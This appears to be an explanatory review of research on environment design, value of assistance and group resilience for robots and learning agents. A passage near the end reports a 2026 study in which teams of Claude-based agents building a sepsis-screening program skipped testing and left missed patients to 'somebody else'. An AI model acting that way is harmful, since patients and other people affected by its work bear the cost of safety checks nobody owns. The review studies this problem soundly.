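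They tested budgets of one to five changes with a 20-minute limit. For the vacuum robot with three changes, on the problems that every method solved, exhaustive search took an average of 230 seconds, the compilation 426, Best First Design with the 2017 estimates 29, and Best First Design with stored values 6. In Elevators with four changes, only the versions with stored values solved any problems, and they solved three in ten.

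The time savings come from examining far fewer designs. In Blocks World with four changes, the compilation examined about 795,000 design states and took 214 seconds, while the fastest version with stored values examined about 1,900 and took 122 seconds. In Exploding Blocks World with two changes, however, the compilation was faster, taking 104 seconds compared with about 178. No method solved a Box World problem with three or more changes.

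### When the robot's result is not what the user expected

A shared reward helps only if it covers everything that matters to the person, but people usually give a robot a short instruction and leave the rest unsaid. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) examines what can go wrong when they do.

In their example, someone asks a greenhouse robot to water plants that stand under heat lamps, expecting it to use a watering pail. The robot takes a hose instead and sprays water everywhere. The hot lamps shatter, the sparks set the plants on fire, and the greenhouse burns. The robot did what the person asked, but the person didn't know it could use a hose and so never thought to forbid it.

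Sikes and colleagues use two planning models, one for the robot as it really is and one for what the person believes about it. Both contain the same goal and the same list of facts. The goal covers only some of the facts, so many different final states can satisfy it. Goal state divergence (GSD) is the set of facts on which the final state the person expects, $s_H$, differs from the one the robot reaches, $s_R$:

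$$GSD = s_H \,\triangle\, s_R$$

The triangle stands for the facts that are true in one state but not in the other. If the person expects "watered, pail used" and the robot produces "watered, hose used, fire", the states differ on "pail used", "hose used" and "fire", so the GSD has size 3.

The measure gives every fact equal weight. A robot that used the pail as expected but left three lights on would also score 3, although that is less serious than a fire. In the master's thesis *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes (2025) suggests that future versions should distinguish harmless differences from dangerous ones. The measure also covers only the end of the task, but a designer can add facts that record what happened along the way, as "hose used" does here.

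### Bounds for an unknown plan

Even a designer who knows what the person believes may not know which plan the person has in mind, since several plans can reach the same goal. Sikes and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds on the size of the true GSD. The upper bound, $GD^{\uparrow}$, is the largest difference between the final states of any plan in the person's model and any plan in the robot's, and the lower bound, $GD^{\downarrow}$, is the smallest. An upper bound of 0 guarantees that the robot ends in exactly the state the person's model predicts.

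Suppose the person's model contains only the plan with the pail, while the robot can use either the pail or the hose. If the robot picks the pail, the states match, so the lower bound is 0. If it picks the hose, the states differ on three facts, so the upper bound is 3. Covering the lamps prevents the fire and lowers the upper bound to 2. Removing the hose lowers it to 0.

Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse changes neither bound, because the robot could still fetch it. In practice, moving it might well be enough, since a robot that minimises effort would probably take the nearer pail. The bounds cover every plan, however wasteful, so relying on them may lead to larger changes than necessary. In an appendix to the thesis, Sikes shows how to count only the robot's optimal plans and the plans a person is reasonably likely to expect, in which case moving the hose could be a solution.

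To calculate the bounds, the program combines both models into a single planning problem with two copies of every fact. The planner completes a plan in the person's copy, then one in the robot's. It then compares the two copies fact by fact, using an "agree" action where they match and a "disagree" action where they don't. For the upper bound, "disagree" has a cost of zero and "agree" has a cost higher than all the ordinary steps could total. A planner that minimises cost therefore looks for the two plans with the most disagreements. For the lower bound, the program swaps the two costs.

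The greenhouse example has four facts. Pairing the pail with the hose gives three unpenalized disagreements and one penalized agreement, on "watered". Pairing the pail with itself gives four penalized agreements. The planner therefore chooses the first pair, and its three disagreements set the upper bound at 3.

### Finding the smallest change

The designer wants the fewest changes that bring the lower bound to 0 and the upper bound within a chosen limit. The program first tries designs with one change. It uses the planner to find a change and a plan in each model so that the two final states match exactly, which ensures that the lower bound is 0. It then calculates the upper bound for that design. If the upper bound is too high, the program rules the design out and tries another with the same number of changes. When none are left, it moves on to two changes. The first design that passes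 therefore uses the fewest possible changes.

With a limit of 0 in the greenhouse, the program might first propose covering the lamps, because the robot could then still use the pail as expected. The upper bound would be 2, so the program would reject this design and continue until it tried removing the hose.

This version allows only changes to the starting state, such as which objects are present, and counts each change as one unit. Sikes and colleagues consider these the easiest changes to make in practice.

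### What the tests measured

Sikes and colleagues tested their program without human participants. They took five problems from each of five planning competition domains and used each original problem as the robot's model. To imitate a person's mistaken beliefs, they deleted five random facts from the starting state, and repeated this five times for each problem. They compared their program with a naive search that tries every possible set of changes.

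| Domain | Their program, first problem | Naive search, first problem | Speed-up over all five problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 74 s | 387 s | 3.8–5.4 times |
| Depot | 36 s | 189 s | 5.2–5.3 times |
| Elevator | 3.7 s | 18 s | 4.8–4.9 times |
| Logistics | 33 s | 50 s | 1.5–1.6 times |
| Zenotravel | 5.1 s | 24 s | 4.1–4.7 times |

The gain was smallest in Logistics because about 29 of the 33 seconds were spent calculating the upper bound, which the naive search also has to calculate. Letting the planner choose the changes reduces only the remaining time.

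The results are weak evidence of how well the method would prevent surprises. Sikes and colleagues built the test problems so that five changes could always remove the divergence completely, so it is unsurprising that the program did this in every domain. They also rewrote the goals so that every plan would lead to the same final state. That removes the source of the trouble in the greenhouse, where "water the plants" could end in two very different ways.

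A small extra test in the thesis is more informative. Sikes added and deleted random facts in Elevator problems without making sure that a perfect design existed. Both bounds fell as the budget rose from one change to five, but reached 0 in only one problem. The March 2026 version of *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan) again reports tests on planning benchmarks.

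### Knowing what the user believes

The method needs a model of the person's beliefs, which designers don't normally have. Sikes and colleagues reply that a designer can learn such a model with existing techniques, then reuse it for other tasks and for other people with similar beliefs. In some workplaces, the beliefs may also be predictable. For example, someone who has worked with an older version of a robot will probably expect the new one to have the same abilities.

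This answer is reasonable for a warehouse where many people use the same robot every day, but less convincing for someone using a robot at home for the first time. Any mistake in a reused model also carries over to every new task and user. An upper bound of 0 is a guarantee only about the modelled beliefs, and the real person may expect something else. The experiments did not test this answer because, unlike those of Kasumba and colleagues, they used no models learned from people.

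The robot's model also has to be right. The program can count "fire" as a difference only if the model includes the fact that water shatters hot lamps. Without that fact, the hose and the pail would differ on just two facts, and a designer who tolerated two differences would leave the hose in place. Sikes describes the changes as a fail-safe and does not expect them to prevent every problem.

An alternative is to ask the people concerned. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), people make modest changes to a robot's surroundings to limit its side effects. The paper gives the example of Amazon, which covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. Sikes and colleagues object that this approach takes too much human effort. But people who can see what the robot is about to do can judge it for themselves, so the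 designer doesn't need a model of their beliefs. *Use of Minimal Abstraction to Address Goal Underspecification* (Hopkins, 2026), another thesis supervised by Sreedharan, instead tackles the user's misunderstanding of what pursuing a goal will lead to.

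## Deciding when agents should help each other, and how Keren connects this to safety

Changes such as covering the greenhouse lamps or removing a chair from the living room come before the robot starts work. Once it has started, another agent may still be able to help, for example by clearing an obstacle or telling the robot its location. But help is often scarce. A drone with enough battery for one flight can't reach every robot that has drifted off course, so someone has to decide which robot to help and when.

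Keren's group bases the decision to help on *value of assistance* (VOA), the expected improvement in an agent's performance from a given act of help at a given moment. The helper has to know what the other agent is trying to do to estimate VOA, which is one reason early goal recognition is useful in a team.

### What one act of help is worth

*Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents* (Amuzig, Dovrat and Keren, 2023) studies robots that follow a planned path using only their internal sensors. Every movement adds a small error, so the robot drifts and its position becomes less certain. The paper models this position as a bell curve that is centred on the planned point and widens as the robot travels. A cost map gives each place a value, with high values for places the robot should avoid.

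The expected cost of a stretch of path is the cost of every place the robot might be, weighted by how likely it is to be there and added up along the way. For help that arrives at point $\tau$,

$$VOA(\tau) = C_{\tau \to end}(\text{no help}) - C_{\tau \to end}(\text{help})$$

Both costs cover only the path from $\tau$ onwards, because everything before that point is the same either way.

The timing matters because the robot starts drifting again as soon as the helper leaves. Early help removes little error and leaves plenty of time for new error to build up, while late help removes more error but benefits the robot over less of its path. A good moment might be just before a dangerous stretch.

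Amuzig and colleagues consider two kinds of help. In *relocation*, the helper puts the robot back on its planned path or escorts it there. In *localization*, the helper only tells the robot where it is, and the robot has to find its own way back, picking up new errors as it goes. Suppose a robot must pass a pit, and falling in costs 10. Without help it has a 30% chance of falling, for an expected cost of 3. Relocation cuts the chance to 5% and the expected cost to 0.5, so the VOA is 2.5. With localization, returning to the path costs 0.4 and the robot then has an 8% chance of falling, for a total expected cost of 1.2 and a VOA of 1.8.

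VOA can also be negative. If the planned path crosses high-penalty ground, a robot that drifts off it may end up on lower-penalty ground, and putting it back on the path would make things worse.

The value of help also depends on what the robot can do for itself. In the paper's example, a drone can help one of two robots, one of which is about to pass an obstacle. If the robots can't sense obstacles, the one near the obstacle needs the drone more. If they can, that robot can use the obstacle as a landmark to correct its position, so it needs the drone less.

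### How well the estimate predicts the savings

To test the measure, Amuzig and colleagues simulated a robot following a straight path on each of 100 random cost maps, with 15 points on each path where help could arrive. For every point, they ran 1,000 simulations with relocation and 1,000 without. VOA was close to the average saving in the simulations, even when the drift rate used to calculate VOA was wrong by up to 25%.

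The point with the largest actual saving also had the highest VOA in 60% of cases. It was among the top two in 85% and the top three in 92%, whereas three random picks out of 15 would include it 20% of the time. Choosing the second-best point often sacrifices little, since several points may offer nearly the same saving. Localization gave similar results, with 5,000 runs at each point. But the straight paths ignored the maps, so the simulations provide little evidence of how much a robot that had planned a sensible route would save by getting help.

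The team then sent a small wheeled robot along a six-metre path in the laboratory. They recorded 47 runs without help and, for each of four help points, 27 runs in which a person moved the robot back to the correct position at that point. They combined these recordings with 1,000 random cost maps, giving 4,000 pairs of map and help point. In 3,999 of them, VOA was within one standard deviation of the measured saving.

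That figure is less impressive than it looks because all 4,000 comparisons reuse the same 155 recordings, and one standard deviation can be a wide margin if individual runs vary a lot. The laboratory test shows that the drift model is realistic enough for a real robot, but the simulations are better evidence that VOA can pick a good moment to help.

### Helping a robot to grasp an object

In *Value of Assistance for Grasping* (2023), Masarwy, Goshen and colleagues apply the same idea to a robot arm that has dropped an object and has no working sensor. The arm knows the object's shape but not exactly how it landed. A second robot can send the arm one sensor reading and has to choose where to take that reading from.

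For each viewpoint, the program considers each position the object might be in and predicts what the sensor would show, how the arm would revise its beliefs, and which grasp the arm would then choose. VOA is the expected rise in the probability of a successful grasp. A reading that makes the arm more certain but doesn't change its choice of grasp adds nothing to VOA.

Masarwy and colleagues tested this on five objects, with six rules for updating the arm's beliefs. Taking the reading from the viewpoint with the highest VOA improved the grasp under four of the rules. It raised the probability of success by an average of about 0.2 with a lidar (a laser distance sensor) and 0.08 with the best rule for a depth camera. The lidar barely helped with a computer mouse, because the arm's first choice of grasp was already the best one in all but one position.

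The other two rules produced essentially no gain. Both compared the outlines of objects in the camera image, but a small object can have nearly the same outline in several positions, and image noise also distorted the outlines. So VOA is useful only if the agent can interpret the help it receives.

### Counting what the help costs

VOA measures the benefit to the agent that gets the help, but not what the helper gives up to provide it. Suppose that helping robot A would save it 5 minutes but take the drone 4, while helping robot B would save it 3 minutes and take the drone 1. VOA is higher for helping A, but the team saves only 1 minute overall if the drone helps A and 2 if it helps B, so the drone should help B.

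Amuzig and colleagues leave the helper's own optimisation, such as saving fuel, to future work. They also warn that VOA values need a common scale before anyone can use them to choose between agents. A robot with a much longer path than another, for instance, may show larger savings only because they add up over more distance. They suggest adjusting for path length, but the right adjustment depends on the application. The experiments therefore test when to help a given robot, and the paper only illustrates the choice between robots.

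In *Incorporating helpful behavior into collaborative planning*, Kamar, Gal and Grosz had already included the cost of helping in an agent's decision about whether to help. Their agents know only part of their partners' plans and may not know in advance whether their help will work.

A helper also has to decide quickly. In *Estimating Value of Assistance for Online POMDP Robotic Agents*, Goshen (2025), a master's student of Keren's, studies robots that see only part of their surroundings and replan as they go. A teammate might help such a robot by moving an obstacle that blocks its view, which is a small piece of environment design during the task. Calculating the exact VOA takes too long because it requires working out the robot's whole future behaviour with and without the change. Goshen reports a shortcut that is fast enough for real-time decisions and accurate enough to choose a useful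 action.

Another project would let the agents settle these questions among themselves. A Technion page describes a planned market in which robots trade information and physical skills at prices that depend on each robot's goals and abilities. The market is meant to help teams perform well and cope with disruption without a central controller.

### Learning together when the surroundings change

Agents can also help one another by sharing what they learn. In *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI* (2021), Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether this helps a group cope better with unexpected changes. Their agents learn by trial and error from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, a taxi finds that a street it uses every day is blocked and tells the other taxis, so they don't each have to discover it.

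The paper defines *group resilience* as the share of its original reward that a group can still earn after a change of limited size. If $\mathcal{U}(M)$ is the group's total reward in the original environment $M$, the group is $C_K$-resilient when

$$\mathcal{U}(M') \ge C_K \cdot \mathcal{U}(M)$$

for every changed environment $M'$ within distance $K$ of the original. A score of 0.6 means that the group keeps at least 60% of its reward. The experiments use a weaker version, which averages over randomly chosen changes and so doesn't guarantee anything about the worst one.

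Because the score is relative, a group that performs poorly can still score well. A group that earns 2 before and after a change scores 1, while a group that falls from 100 to 60 scores 0.6. Keren and colleagues point out that a group that does nothing may look highly resilient, and they recommend considering the score together with the reward.

They ran tests in three simulated settings. In one, taxis pick up and deliver passengers. In Harvest, agents gather apples that grow back more slowly if the group picks too many in one place. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Once the agents were performing reasonably well, the program changed their starting positions, added walls, or moved passengers or apples. The distance $K$ sums the differences in rewards and in the results of actions across all the situations an agent could be in. Counting the changes would be misleading,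 because reversing one important reward can matter more than adding several walls.

One set of groups had no communication, and the others used four different forms of it:

- **Social influence:** agents send the messages that most affect what the others do next.
- **Mandatory broadcast:** agents send out their most surprising experiences, meaning those in which the reward differed most from what they expected.
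- **Self-centred signals:** agents learn to send symbols that would have reduced their own surprise.
- **Group-centred signals:** agents learn to send symbols that would have reduced the surprise of the whole group.

The paper calls this surprise "misalignment", a term unrelated here to whether an AI system shares human values. The table gives the average share of reward each group kept after the largest changes ($K = 200$).

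| Communication | Cleanup | Harvest | Taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Social influence | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Mandatory broadcast | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Self-centred signals | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Group-centred signals | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Every form of communication helped after large changes, most clearly in Cleanup. Groups with group-centred signals also started from a much higher reward there (11.4 compared with 3.6), so a low starting reward doesn't explain their better result. After small changes, the benefit depended on the setting. With $K = 50$, the taxis kept 67% of their reward without communication and 67–74% with it. Communication raised the share kept from 64% to 72–81% in Harvest, and from 62% to 64–78% in Cleanup.

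Even the best groups lost more than 60% of their reward after the largest changes. The results come from only eight repetitions and vary considerably, so the ranking of the four methods is uncertain. In Harvest, for example, the gap between no communication and group-centred signals was 0.11, and the standard deviation of each score was 0.12.

The version published in 2025, *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* by Shraga, Azran and colleagues, keeps the hypothesis that collaboration is key to group resilience. An independent study from the same year, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Li, Mao and colleagues, found that training agents to cooperate better made them more resilient under mild uncertainty, but that the link weakened as disturbances grew. In Keren's experiments, by contrast, communication made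 a bigger proportional difference after the largest changes than after small ones. The two studies use different tasks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the benefit seen in Keren's experiments may not carry over to other settings. Li and colleagues also found that agents that coped with one kind of disturbance could fail under another.

### Sharing only what is surprising

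Agents that share selected experiences can learn better than agents that share everything. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren have each agent store its experiences and learn by going back over them. Each experience records the situation, the action, the reward and what happened next. Each agent also copies a small number of its experiences, the most surprising ones, into the other agents' stores.

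The measure of surprise is the *temporal-difference error*,

$$|R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S', a') - Q(S, A)|$$

Here $Q(S, A)$ is the total future reward the agent expected from action $A$ in situation $S$, $R$ is the reward it received, $S'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose an agent expected a total of 2, received 1 and reached a situation worth 6. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 1 + 5.4 − 2 = 4.4, so the outcome was much better than the agent expected. In the main version, an agent shares an experience if the error is in roughly the top tenth of its recent errors.

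The largest reported gain came in Pursuit, a game in which several agents must surround a target. The average reward rose from 181.4 without sharing to 454.5 with it. In a team battle game, the score halfway through training was −19.0 without sharing and 5.5 with it.

In Pursuit, sharing every experience did slightly worse than sharing none. Sharing a small random selection helped little. The best results came from sharing between 1% and 10% of experiences, chosen for how surprising they were, so both the quantity and the choice mattered.

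The method assumes that all the agents have the same abilities and that the environment reacts to them in the same way. The sender uses its own surprise to guess what will be useful to the receiver, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't expect this to work between very different agents. For example, a drone's most surprising experience may be no use to a wheeled robot. VOA avoids this because it is based on the effect on the agent being helped, but it requires more computation.

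### When working in a team makes agents less careful

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found that teamwork can make large language model agents less safe. They compared single agents with teams in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude. One task was to write a program that selects which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose what to give up.

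The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's. With the Mythos Preview model, the share caught was about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from how the model behaved alone, or from how a team did on another task.

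Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

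This result is compatible with the claim that collaboration makes groups more resilient, because the two papers make different comparisons. Keren and colleagues compare groups that communicate with groups that don't, and never with a single agent. Their agents keep learning from rewards after their surroundings change, and are scored on the reward they earn. The language models in the sepsis task were no longer training, their surroundings stayed the same, and the safety goal conflicted with a business goal. Each programmer also wrote only its own part of the program, so it could do that part well while nobody checked whether the whole program was safe.

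Messages about blocked roads help when every taxi has a reason to act on them. In the sepsis teams, some agents saw the harm but treated it as somebody else's job. VOA can estimate the value of checking the finished program, but someone still has to be responsible for making that estimate and acting on it.

### How Keren describes the link to safety

In this work, Keren addresses safety most directly in the abstract of the 2021 resilience paper, which says that AI agents must be robust to unexpected changes to operate safely in the real world. Safety here means that agents keep working when a road closes or a resource moves. The 2025 version replaces "safely" with "effectively", so the argument doesn't depend on the link to safety. The work on goal state divergence has a more concrete safety motive, since it tries to prevent a robot from causing harm that its user didn't foresee.

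Elsewhere, Keren mostly talks about collaboration. In the abstract for a November talk, Keren (2023) wrote that agents need to be able to judge for themselves how much they could help others and how much they would gain from help. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded part of the work on selective sharing.

The October 2025 talk, "Encouraging Autonomous Agents to Behave Nicely", has the same theme. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem announcement, a central challenge is to teach agents to recognise when another agent needs help, when helping is worthwhile, and how helping fits with their own goals. The announcement also lists extensions to settings where agents see only part of what is happening, and applications in energy systems. Searches for interviews, recorded talks and recent papers found no statement by Keren on catastrophic risk, regulation or the alignment of large language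 models.
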